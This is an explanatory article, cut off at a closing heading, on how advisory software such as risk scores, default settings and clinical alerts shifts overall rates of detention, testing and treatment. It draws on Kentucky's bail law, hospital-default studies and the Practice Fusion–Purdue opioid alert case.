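# How advisory AI shifts the overall rate of testing, treatment, denial and detention

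## What does it mean for advice to shift a base rate, and why does case review miss it?

An advisory system is software that recommends, ranks, scores or prompts while a person formally decides. In many American courts, a judge sees a risk score before choosing whether to release a defendant or detain him until trial. Doctors see alerts in the electronic record as they prescribe. The person can disagree with the software and is responsible for the decision, but the software can still change how often a whole court system detains or a whole health service treats. Practice Fusion, a maker of medical-records software, took nearly $1 million from an opioid company for an alert meant to raise opioid prescribing, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020).

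Advice shifts the base rate of intervention when it changes the share of eligible cases in which people take a given action, such as a test, treatment, denial, detention or escalation to someone more senior. A court that detains 300 of the 1,000 defendants it could lawfully hold has a base rate of detention of 30%.

Statisticians and doctors also use "base rate" to mean the prevalence of a condition, which is different from the base rate of intervention. In 2017 two American heart associations lowered the blood pressure at which a person counts as hypertensive. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, by Paul Muntner and colleagues, estimated that the new definition raised the prevalence of hypertension among US adults from 31.9% to 45.6%, without any change in their blood pressure. The share of adults whom the guidelines advised to take medication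 rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. That share is a recommendation rate, meaning the share of cases in which an adviser, such as a printed guideline or a piece of software, favours the action, whether or not anyone follows the advice. The base rate of intervention would be the share of adults who actually take the medication.

The base rate can differ from the recommendation rate because people make the final decisions. An override is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and overrides are common. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes the first randomised field trial of such a score, in which judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time. The other 30% is a poor measure of the judges' independence, because a judge who would have released the defendant anyway also counts as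 following advice to release. Overrides in opposite directions also cancel out, so a court can override often and still detain at exactly the rate the tool recommends.

### Borderline cases

A borderline case is one on which competent professionals would disagree, so either decision passes review. Cardiologists have tried to identify such cases in advance. An expert panel scored 198 typical clinical scenarios for procedures that reopen or bypass narrowed heart arteries, using a scale from 1 to 9 (Thomas, Parzynski and colleagues, 2015, *Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Utilization and Appropriateness across the United States*). A median score of 7 to 9 meant "appropriate", 1 to 3 meant "inappropriate", and 4 to 6 meant "uncertain", which the cardiology societies later changed to "may be appropriate".

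The middle band can be very wide. In *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions in Patients With Stable Coronary Artery Disease*, Hess, Kini and colleagues (2020) applied criteria of this kind to 2,611 elective procedures in US veterans' hospitals and classed 29.8% as appropriate, 10.4% as rarely appropriate, and 59.8% as "may be appropriate". This gives no support to the idea that borderline cases are rare, but it is only a rough guide to how many there are. It leaves out patients whose doctors considered the procedure and decided against it, and a panel's middling score is not the same as an observed split among doctors.

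### A worked example

Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a year. In 20,000 of them any competent professional would intervene, and in 60,000 none would. The other 20,000 are borderline, and professionals intervene in half of them. After the service adopts an AI adviser, decisions in the clear cases stay the same, but professionals intervene in 65% of the borderline ones.

| Kind of case | Cases a year | Interventions without the adviser | Interventions with the adviser |
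|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly needs the intervention | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Borderline | 20,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Clearly does not need it | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 30,000 (30%) | 33,000 (33%) |

The service now carries out 3,000 more interventions a year, a 10% increase. An auditor reviews 200 files at random. About 40 are borderline, and professionals intervened in about 26 of those. Before the adviser was introduced, they would have intervened in about 20. A competent colleague might have made any of the 26 decisions, and the auditor correctly finds no indefensible decision in the files.

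Even if she judged every decision in all 100,000 files, she would still find none that was indefensible. She could count interventions instead, but in a sample of 200 files she would expect 66 where there used to be 60, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. She also couldn't identify the 3,000 marginal cases, meaning those whose outcome changes because the tool is present. On paper they look just like the 10,000 borderline interventions that would have happened without it.

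In general, let *c* be the share of cases that clearly need the intervention, *b* the borderline share, and *s* the share of borderline cases in which people intervene. The base rate is then *c* + *bs*, so a change in *s* moves it by *b* times that change. In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, the base rate can be anything from *c* to *c* + *b* (20% to 40% in the example) without a single indefensible decision. When *b* is small, an adviser can move the rate far only by causing clear errors, which case review can catch.

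A shift of this size can happen without anyone obeying the software blindly. Suppose the tool recommends intervention in every case that clearly needs it and in 80% of the borderline ones, or 36% of all cases. Professionals follow its advice in half of the borderline cases. In the other half they ignore it and split evenly, as they always have. They then intervene in 8,000 borderline cases on the tool's advice and 5,000 on their own judgement, for the total of 13,000 in the table. They also override the tool about 5,000 times, so someone who looked only at the overrides might well conclude that the professionals were limiting the software's influence.

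### Errors and rates

Case review checks decisions one at a time for error, so it tests only whether each decision was correct. It does not measure a rate, which is a property of a set of decisions. Appeals, malpractice suits and peer review mostly work the same way, with someone examining a single file to judge whether the person who decided it made a mistake.

Long before advisory software was common, medical researchers found that reviewing individual cases can miss most of the difference in how often doctors use a procedure. *Does Inappropriate Use Explain Geographic Variations in the Use of Health Care* (1987) compared areas of the United States where doctors used three procedures at high, average and low rates. The researchers sampled patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, who had undergone one of the procedures in 1981, and judged each case from a detailed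 review of the medical record. Doctors in the high-use area performed coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, 2.3 times as often as doctors in the low-use area. Yet the researchers judged fairly similar shares of the angiographies appropriate, 72% in the high-use area and 81% in the low-use area. For every 100 angiographies in the low-use area, of which about 81 were appropriate, there were 230 in the high-use area, of which about 166 were appropriate. A careful reviewer might have noticed the extra doubtful procedures, but stopping every doubtful procedure in both areas would still have left the high-use area with about twice as many angiographies.

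Thomas and colleagues found much the same for stents and similar procedures in 2010, in a registry of 380,981 patients. They sorted regional health markets into fifths by how often doctors performed the procedures. The average rate rose from 4.6 per 1,000 Medicare patients in the lowest fifth to 10.8 in the highest, while the inappropriate share barely changed, from 3.9% to 4.1%. However, some files held too little information to classify, and their share rose from 11.3% of procedures in the lowest fifth to 14.3% in the highest. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some of these procedures were avoidable, so the true inappropriate share may have risen more than the figures show. Case review does sometimes pick up part of a difference in rates. They cite an older study of 23 counties by Leape and colleagues, in which inappropriate use accounted for 28% of the variation in angiography rates,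 although the correlation was no longer significant when the researchers left out one county.

Comparisons between regions have another weakness, because patients in one place may be sicker. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) avoids most of this problem by comparing doctors within the same emergency department. The study used records of more than two million visits to 105 departments run by the US veterans' health service, and adjusted for time of arrival, room, the patient's age and sex, and the severity score from triage. Among patients with chest pain, a doctor at the 10th percentile of admission rates admitted 32.6% to hospital, and a doctor at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6%. Patients' prior health was unrelated to their doctor's admission rate, so it did not explain the gap. Patients of the high-admitting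 doctors were no less likely to die within 30 days or within a year.

These comparisons involved no advisory software, so they are evidence of how far rates can differ through professional discretion alone. Coussens and Ly offer several explanations that they cannot separate with their data. Some doctors may be better at telling serious cases from minor ones, and some may tolerate uncertainty better. Or two doctors may agree on a patient's risk but admit at different levels of risk.

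### The cut-off as a value judgement

Software that turns a risk score into a recommendation also needs such a level, though the people who use it may never see the number. The tool ranks cases by risk and recommends intervention only for those above the level. Where the level is set is separate from how well the tool ranks the cases. Two tools can rank the same cases identically and still recommend intervention for 20% of them in one hospital and 40% in another, because someone set the levels differently.

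The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random case in which the outcome occurs than to a random case in which it does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The calculation covers every possible cutoff for flagging a case, so AUC does not depend on which one is chosen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six American pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, but it is impossible to work out from those figures how many defendants any of the tools would flag.

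In diabetes screening, a small change in the risk threshold can noticeably change how many people are tested. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults from survey data. Earlier research had suggested that screening is worthwhile for people with a risk above 1.5%. At that threshold, about 85% of all adults would be tested, but only 76% of White adults. Lowering the threshold to roughly 1% for White adults would raise their share to 85%, or nine more people in every hundred, without changing anyone's risk score or the order of the patients.

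The right threshold for intervening depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *F* be the harm of a needless intervention, *M* the harm of a missed one, and *p* the probability that the case needs the intervention. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from intervening and *pM* from holding back, so intervening does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%, and if a miss is nine times as bad, it should be 10%. Working backwards, a threshold of 1.5% implies, in this simple model, that one missed case is about 66 times as bad as one needless test. All of this assumes calibrated scores, meaning that about one in ten of the cases with a score of 10% need the intervention.

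Data can help to estimate the consequences of each kind of error, but they cannot settle how much a wrongly detained defendant should weigh against a crime by a released one. This is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". They interpret differences between lenient and severe judges as preferences for one type of error over the other. Many borderline cases arise from such differences in threshold. Two doctors may agree that a patient's risk is 8% but disagree about whether to act, because one acts at 5% and the other at 10%, and neither has made a mistake. An adviser with a built-in threshold bases its advice to both doctors, and to everyone else who uses it, on that same threshold.

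Agencies and developers often present that answer as a technical fact. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Austrian public employment service scored job seekers on their chances of finding work and gave less support to those with the best and worst prospects. The service called its system objective. Sweden, by contrast, uses statistical profiling to direct extra support to the people with the lowest prospects. The paper also cites the developers of PATTERN, an American criminal risk tool, who offered nearly equal AUCs across racial groups as evidence of its neutrality. Equal AUCs don't establish neutrality, because the tool's effect on people also depends on where the cutoff score is set.

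How often a tool's flags are right depends partly on how common the outcome is, which the AUC does not reflect. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of "high-risk" flags are correct when half of all people go on to have the outcome, but only about 10% are correct when 3% do. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) adds that the AUC averages over cut-offs the decision-maker may never use, so it can favour the wrong model. A buyer who compares two tools on AUC alone learns very little about what either would do to the rate.

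### Shifts that people choose and shifts that nobody chooses

A shift in a rate is not necessarily a fault, since many organisations buy advisory tools to produce one. Virginia's legislature brought in a risk score for sentencing mainly so that judges would imprison fewer low-risk offenders, and hospitals install decision support so that more patients get the care that guidelines recommend. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled controlled trials of such software. Across 122 studies, the software raised the share of patients who received the desired care by 5.8 percentage points. The review *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* calls this result modest, but it is nearly twice the shift in the worked example.

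A shift can also happen by accident, when a vendor retrains a model or a hospital keeps the software's default cut-off. Whether intended or not, a shift can do good or harm. The 3,000 extra interventions in the example might go to people whom doctors used to under-treat, or they might bring cost and risk to people who would have done as well without them. The example doesn't show which. A shift is worrying when nobody openly chose it and nobody measured it, because then no one has publicly weighed *F* against *M* and no one can notice that the balance has changed.

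The evidence from the courts on how often this happens is fairly reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and in the randomised trial, judges who saw the score made wrong predictions about reoffending about as often as those who did not. But a shift from 30% to 33% is also modest, and a trial of 1,891 cases, like this one, would probably fail to detect it.

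## How can advice that people are free to ignore change what they do in bulk?

An adviser can change how often people intervene in borderline cases without changing anyone's view of the facts. A small difference in how much work each option takes, or in who gets blamed if things go wrong, can decide such a case. Individual doctors and judges also have leanings, but these differ and partly cancel out, whereas software used across a whole service pushes decisions the same way every time.

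### The cut-off

Kentucky legislators set the cut-off for a bail recommendation far from judges' existing practice. After an arrest, a court officer scores the defendant on a checklist and telephones a judge, who decides within minutes whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist used from March 2011. A new charge while another case is pending adds seven points, a past failure to appear in court adds two, and the lack of a verified means of support adds one. Totals up to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011, a new state law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

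Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that the advice to be lenient covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14. A cut-off of 2 would have advised judges to be stricter than they already were. Kentucky passed the law because the number of people it locked up had grown sharply, so in this case the choice to encourage leniency was deliberate and public.

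Where the software draws the line between risk labels can affect decisions even when the recommendation is the same on both sides. Under the new law, defendants with 5 points and defendants with 6 points got the same advice, but the officer described the first group to the judge as low risk and the second as moderate. Albright estimates that judges released people just below that line without money bail 9.9 percentage points more often than people just above it. The judges heard only the labels, not the points, so they could not tell how close the two groups were.

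### Defaults

A default is an option that the software has already filled in and that takes effect unless the user changes it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of small design changes in hospital record systems, describes a hospital where staff wanted doctors to order more platelet counts after blood transfusions. After the staff made the test a default, orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4%. After the staff reversed the default, orders fell back to 7.5%. The fall makes it unlikely that some other change at the hospital caused the rise. It also suggests that doctors who were ordering the test for more than half their patients were never convinced that those patients needed it.

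The review covers nine changes of default, and every study reported an improvement. Such uniform results are suspicious, and the reviewers judged three of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Studies with a comparison group also find effects, but the sizes vary widely. Patel and colleagues changed doctors' search results for brand-name drugs to list only generic versions. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that generic prescribing rose by 10.5% for beta blockers and 4% for statins, compared with doctors who kept the old display. A 2.1% rise for proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, could have been chance. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* describes a randomised trial at 36 primary care sites and emergency departments, in which a default of 10 tablets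 raised the share of opioid prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points.

*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports the largest of these effects on prescribing. After a health system made a 90-day supply the default for statins, the share of prescriptions for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Hispanic patients had been 19.9 percentage points less likely than White patients to get the longer supply, and that gap shrank to 6.9 points. A default can therefore narrow differences between groups while changing the overall rate, because fewer decisions depend on what each doctor happens to think of.

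The size of the effect depends partly on what people were doing before the advice was introduced. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* reports that a default setting for opioid prescriptions had a clear effect only where few prescribers were following national guidance, because there was little left to change where most already followed it.

But a default can change details of treatment, such as the number of tablets, without changing how many people get it. *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* found eight articles on opioid defaults, six of which reported lower doses. In one of the six, doctors wrote about as many opioid prescriptions a month as before. A default can change the base rate of intervention only if it applies to the decision whether to act at all, as it did with the platelet counts.

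Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a default of this kind together with an algorithm. The algorithm searched medical records from a network of cancer clinics and picked out 562 patients with advanced disease. For a randomly chosen group of them, the system ordered a palliative care consultation, which the doctor could cancel by giving a reason. In that group, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. They were also less likely to receive cancer drugs at the end of life (6% compared with 16%). The default applied only to the consultation, so anyone monitoring only the consultation rate would have missed the change in drug treatment.

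Defaults work partly because they are convenient. The opioid default in the "nudge" study reduced the number of keystrokes prescribers needed, even at the site where it barely changed what they prescribed. Doctors may also take a default as a sign of what is normal. In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, a trainee surgeon said the pre-filled number probably made staff think it was the right amount for the operation and added, referring to a widely used records system, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Someone at the hospital or the vendor chose that number, possibly for no medical reason.

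### Menus and prompts

Software also affects rates through the options it lists. One emergency department removed every urine test but one from its standard menu, leaving a basic analysis followed by a microscope exam if needed. Munigala and colleagues found that the rate of urine cultures fell by 46.6%, although the plausible range is 15.6% to 66.2%. Patel's generic-drug search changed the menu as much as the default. In both studies the designers removed options, so the results show little about the effect of order alone. Being first on a list probably has some of the effect of being the default, since the first option is the easiest to find.

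A prompt affects which decisions people think about. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* describes a trial in which an algorithm estimated each cancer patient's risk of dying within six months. Doctors got a text on the morning of any appointment with a patient whose risk was 10% or more, reminding them to discuss the patient's wishes for care. They also received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the texts' timing.

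Still, the design pushes only towards more conversations. Doctors get no text about a patient at 9%, and no text advises against a conversation. Doctors who act on even a few of the messages have more conversations than before, while those who ignore them all carry on as usual. When prompts recommend a single action, users who follow them selectively will weaken the shift but won't reverse it.

### Unequal effort

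Some systems let users accept advice with a click but ask for a written reason to reject it. Parikh's palliative care order worked this way, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the default from the effect of having to justify an exception.

The extra effort of departing from the advice can be too slight to matter much. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason if they wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant. According to The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015), some just wrote or said "flight risk" or "danger". Even a stricter requirement doesn't guarantee that people will follow the advice. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite research on a child-welfare hotline where workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the software, but were still less likely to follow its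 recommendation when the risk score on the screen was wrong.

Even balanced advice can also shift the overall rate if people override it mostly in one direction, as officers have done in US immigration detention. The direction can depend on who is affected. Lee and colleagues describe an early version of Albright's research on Kentucky, which found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

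### Protection from blame

A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a mistake that everyone can see. If the judge keeps the same person in jail, nobody will ever learn whether he would have behaved. Albright argues that a recommendation to release makes releasing someone less risky for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the case goes wrong.

In her model, a judge considers only the trouble a decision may bring them. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and let *M* be the public criticism the judge would then face. Let *q* be the probability that money bail leaves the defendant in jail, and *D* the trouble the judge would face for having detained someone. The judge sets money bail when *pM* is greater than *qD*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *qD*/*M*. Suppose this threshold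 is 20%. If an official recommendation to release halves *M*, the threshold rises to 40%. The judge now releases everyone whose *p* is between 20% and 40% without money bail, even though the judge's opinion of how risky they are hasn't changed.

Kentucky's 2011 law offered an unusual chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score. Courts often introduce the two together, which makes it impossible to tell which one changed decisions. In Kentucky, officers were already calculating risk levels and could tell judges about them before the law added a recommendation, and the calculation stayed the same afterwards. If recommendations work only by informing people, this one should have had almost no effect on decisions.

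Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. She left out offences for which the law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since those cases would have disappeared from the courts for other reasons. She first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of the first group without money bail. Relative to the high-risk group, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

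The second comparison covers only defendants with scores near the cut-off of 14, whom Albright calls marginal cases whether or not their outcome changed. After the law, judges released defendants just below the cut-off without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Besides getting a different recommendation, the higher-scoring group carried a "high risk" label and had more previous felony convictions, and the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

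The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges were now hearing it for the first time, part of the 6.2-point effect would come from the label. To estimate that part, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, and the ratio suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. She calculates that being labelled high instead of moderate risk could account for a gap of at most 8.1 points. If the label was new to judges in the other fifth of cases, it would explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the effect of the recommendation alone lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

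Albright's figure for these cases has fallen across drafts, from 50% in March 2024 to 40% in the November 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and 30–40% in the latest full draft, dated April 2025. Her current abstract also gives 30–40%. This range allows for uncertainty about the labels but not for sampling error, which is considerable because she had less than three months of data from before the law.

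A further check supports the main result. Among defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a risk score of zero, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges had little need for software to see that these defendants were low risk, so new information is a poor explanation for the increase.

It is harder to show that judges were trying to avoid blame. The law began recommending leniency on the same day it began requiring judges to give a reason for departing from that recommendation, so some may have complied to save effort, even when little was at stake. Others may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Albright says only that her results are consistent with judges protecting themselves from blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides some support for that explanation with evidence from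 judicial elections. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, when ignoring it could have lost them their jobs, and returned to normal soon afterward. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the judges do not seem to have become better at spotting danger.

### Retraining on decisions the tool has influenced

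Developers often train advisory software on past decisions, which partly reflect the software's own advice once it has been in use for a while. In the earlier example, the adviser recommended intervention in 80% of borderline cases and professionals intervened in 65%. Suppose the developer retrains the adviser on these records, and the new version recommends whatever professionals did in more than half of similar cases. It will then recommend intervention in every borderline case. If professionals still follow the advice half the time and otherwise split evenly, they will intervene in 75% of borderline cases. The base rate will rise from 33% to 35%, without anyone having decided on this second increase.

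Retraining can also shrink a shift. A version that copied the proportions in the records would recommend intervention in 65% of borderline cases. Professionals would then intervene in 57.5% of them, and the base rate would fall to 31.5%, closer to the original 30%. The outcome depends on how the developer turns a prediction into advice and how much independent judgement the records still contain. These results are arithmetic, and it is much less clear how often either pattern occurs in practice.

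Training a tool on outcomes instead of decisions avoids some of the problem but creates another. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so court records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If the tool's advice leads judges to detain a certain kind of defendant more often, its developer will have fewer and fewer cases that could show the advice was wrong.

### When advice fails to move people

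The Kentucky law is also a standard example of advice that achieved less than its supporters hoped. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. She found that judges greatly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and both changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cannot show how much of the effect she found lasted.

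The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen to 100%. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, and so went against the advice in most cases.

Release without money bail rose by 15 points, while release overall rose by only 4. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is probably mainly due to the many defendants who can pay bail. When a judge stops requiring money, these defendants go home as they would have anyway, but without having to pay. The recommendation therefore changed the rate of money bail far more than the rate of detention, and an evaluation that measured only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the law's effect.

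Virginia's judges, too, used their risk scores less over time. In a study of felony sentencing there, summarised by Lee and colleagues, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges often made an exception for young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high risk.

Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university during the 2022 cycle. They built two models that predicted the office's admission decisions about equally well. The models differed only in that one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, with the model chosen at random for each application. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage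 points, which is well within the range of chance. Larger disagreements between the models did not consistently produce larger effects.

This is good evidence that expert reviewers don't mechanically follow a number on a screen, but weaker evidence about overall rates. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point, and one point is almost a fifth of the office's 5.4% admission rate. The two models also had practically the same average score, so the experiment did not test the effect of a more generous or stricter tool. Finally, the office presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, without the kind of recommendation that made the difference in Kentucky.

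Sometimes advice fails because there is too much of it. People who see many warnings tend to start dismissing them unread, which is called alert fatigue. The study of the opioid "nudge" contrasts defaults, which saved prescribers work, with alerts and reminders, which add to it and may contribute to stress. Designers know about the problem and limit their prompts. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates* describes software that suggests cheaper drugs only if the patient would otherwise pay at least $5 and the saving is large enough. A tool that makes many recommendations can therefore have less influence than one that seldom interrupts, so counting recommendations is not enough to measure influence.

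### When a shift is likely to be large and lasting

Advice can shift the overall rate most where many cases are borderline and the tool's advice on them consistently differs from current practice in one direction. Kentucky's recommendation was lenient in 90% of cases, for example, while judges were lenient in 32%. The admissions models constantly disagreed with each other, but equally in both directions.

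The rate must also have room to move. A default that promotes what nearly everyone already does will have little effect on it, and so will advice about something in fixed supply. Albright contrasts bail with housing for homeless people. Judges can demand money bail as often as they like, whereas a score that ranks people by need changes who gets a home but not how many homes there are. Places at a selective college are limited too, which is another reason not to generalise from the admissions experiment to tests, denials or detention. Those are limited mainly by staff, money and space, and some systems are far from reaching these limits.

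A shift seems to last largely when following the advice is the easier course each time. Three of the default studies in the hospital review tracked effects for a year or more, and in all three the effects persisted. The statin study counted prescriptions for 14 months after the change and found a similarly strong effect. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had to give up a familiar practice and could return to it by saying two words on the telephone. Fear of blame may strengthen advice for a time, but the election study suggests that this effect fades once the public stops watching.

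People may keep following a default without having changed their minds. More than half of the transfusion patients got platelet counts while the default was in place, but almost all of the increase disappeared once the default was removed. A hospital that buys a new records system or accepts a vendor's update could undo a shift of that size without knowing it had happened.

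## Has anyone changed an advisory tool in order to move a rate?

Kentucky's legislature did so openly, by passing a law. Outsiders learned of two other American cases only later. A criminal investigation revealed that a software company had taken money to make doctors prescribe more of one kind of opioid, and press reports revealed that the immigration agency had reprogrammed its risk tool so that it never recommended releasing anyone.

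### An opioid alert in free software

Practice Fusion gave doctors free medical-records software. Tens of thousands of health workers used it, and drug companies paid for some of the clinical alerts they saw. In January 2020, as part of a deal that deferred its prosecution, the company accepted as true the account of one such alert in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). That document refers to the client only as "Pharma Co. X", but the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* identifies it as Purdue, the maker of OxyContin.

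Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which act over many hours. Its leading one is officially labelled only for pain that is severe enough to need round-the-clock treatment and that other drugs cannot control. Immediate-release opioids are less dangerous and were less profitable for Purdue.

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in autumn 2013. They discussed using Practice Fusion's software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but did not pursue such an alert. By March 2015 a Practice Fusion sales representative was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling because doctors had become hesitant about high doses. Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to influence those doctors.

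In April 2015 an employee calculated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional revenue. An earlier version of his spreadsheet listed the sources of that revenue: patients who stayed on a steady dose for two years, patients who switched from immediate-release drugs, and patients new to extended-release ones. He told colleagues to leave the return on investment (ROI) out of the written proposal, writing, "We'll walk the client through the ROI."

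Purdue treated the alert as advertising. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), the company admitted that a marketing employee had proposed it as a "tactic" for 2016 to increase extended-release prescriptions. Purdue paid $959,700 from the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands: $144,600 for an analysis of past records and $815,100 for work on the alert. Practice Fusion had added a research study to its proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. The contract committed both companies to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product, so someone who read only the contract would have had little reason to suspect a sales campaign.

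### Three alerts and a menu

The program went live on July 6, 2016, and consisted of three alerts. The first encouraged health workers to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had two scores of 4 or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. The third called for a follow-up plan if the patient had reported pain of 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. Recording pain scores, as the first alert encouraged, could therefore trigger the other two.

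For the plan, the software offered a drop-down menu of nine entries in alphabetical order, from "adjuvant pharmacotherapy" to surgery. Opioid therapy was sixth, with a note in brackets that it could be short-acting or extended-release. The menu named no brand, but Purdue was likely to benefit anyway, because by its own account it had 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

Prosecutors objected that this menu put extended-release opioids "on equal footing" with the other treatments, contrary to accepted medical practice, although nothing on the menu was false and a doctor could just as easily pick physical therapy. Four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published a guideline that preferred non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and advised doctors who did start an opioid to begin with an immediate-release one. Employees at both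 companies had reviewed the guideline while developing the alert but did not build its recommendations into it. The menu listed extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid, and for patients whose pain was moderate or short-lived.

### What the alert did to prescribing

Practice Fusion presented its first results to Purdue in December 2016. In less than five months, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 health workers. The company reported a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, which was largest in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine.

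The same presentation compared changes in patients' pain scores across treatments. Extended-release opioids ranked last, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain. This is weak evidence about the drugs, because doctors tend to give them to patients whose pain is hardest to treat, but it gave the companies no medical reason to want more prescriptions. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting expressed reservations and considered pausing the program. The program continued, and Practice Fusion did not explain its commercial purpose in the papers it gathered for Purdue's legal review.

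Purdue had agreed to a one-year run ending in June 2017, but the alert stayed in the software until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times in all.

How much the alert raised the prescribing rate is unknown. The *Statement of Facts* states in a heading that the alert "resulted in additional prescriptions" of Purdue's drugs, and Practice Fusion agreed not to dispute this. The only evidence it gives there is that health workers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Much of that difference may not be due to the alerts, which appeared for patients in pain. The health workers who received them probably treated more such patients and would have prescribed more opioids anyway.

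The "general shift" has a different weakness. Practice Fusion's charts showed the two kinds of opioid relative to each other, so the extended-release share would rise if doctors only cut back on the immediate-release kind. The Statement gives no controlled estimate comparing similar doctors or patients with and without the alert.

The sales forecast of 2,777 additional patients was meant to win a contract, but it roughly indicates the scale the company had in mind. It amounts to about one additional patient for every 35 of the 97,000 health workers, and about one for every 2,700 patients for whom the alert appeared in its first five months. A shift of that size would have been worth around ten times what Purdue paid, yet almost no individual doctor could have noticed it in their own prescribing.

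### Why no single prescription revealed the scheme

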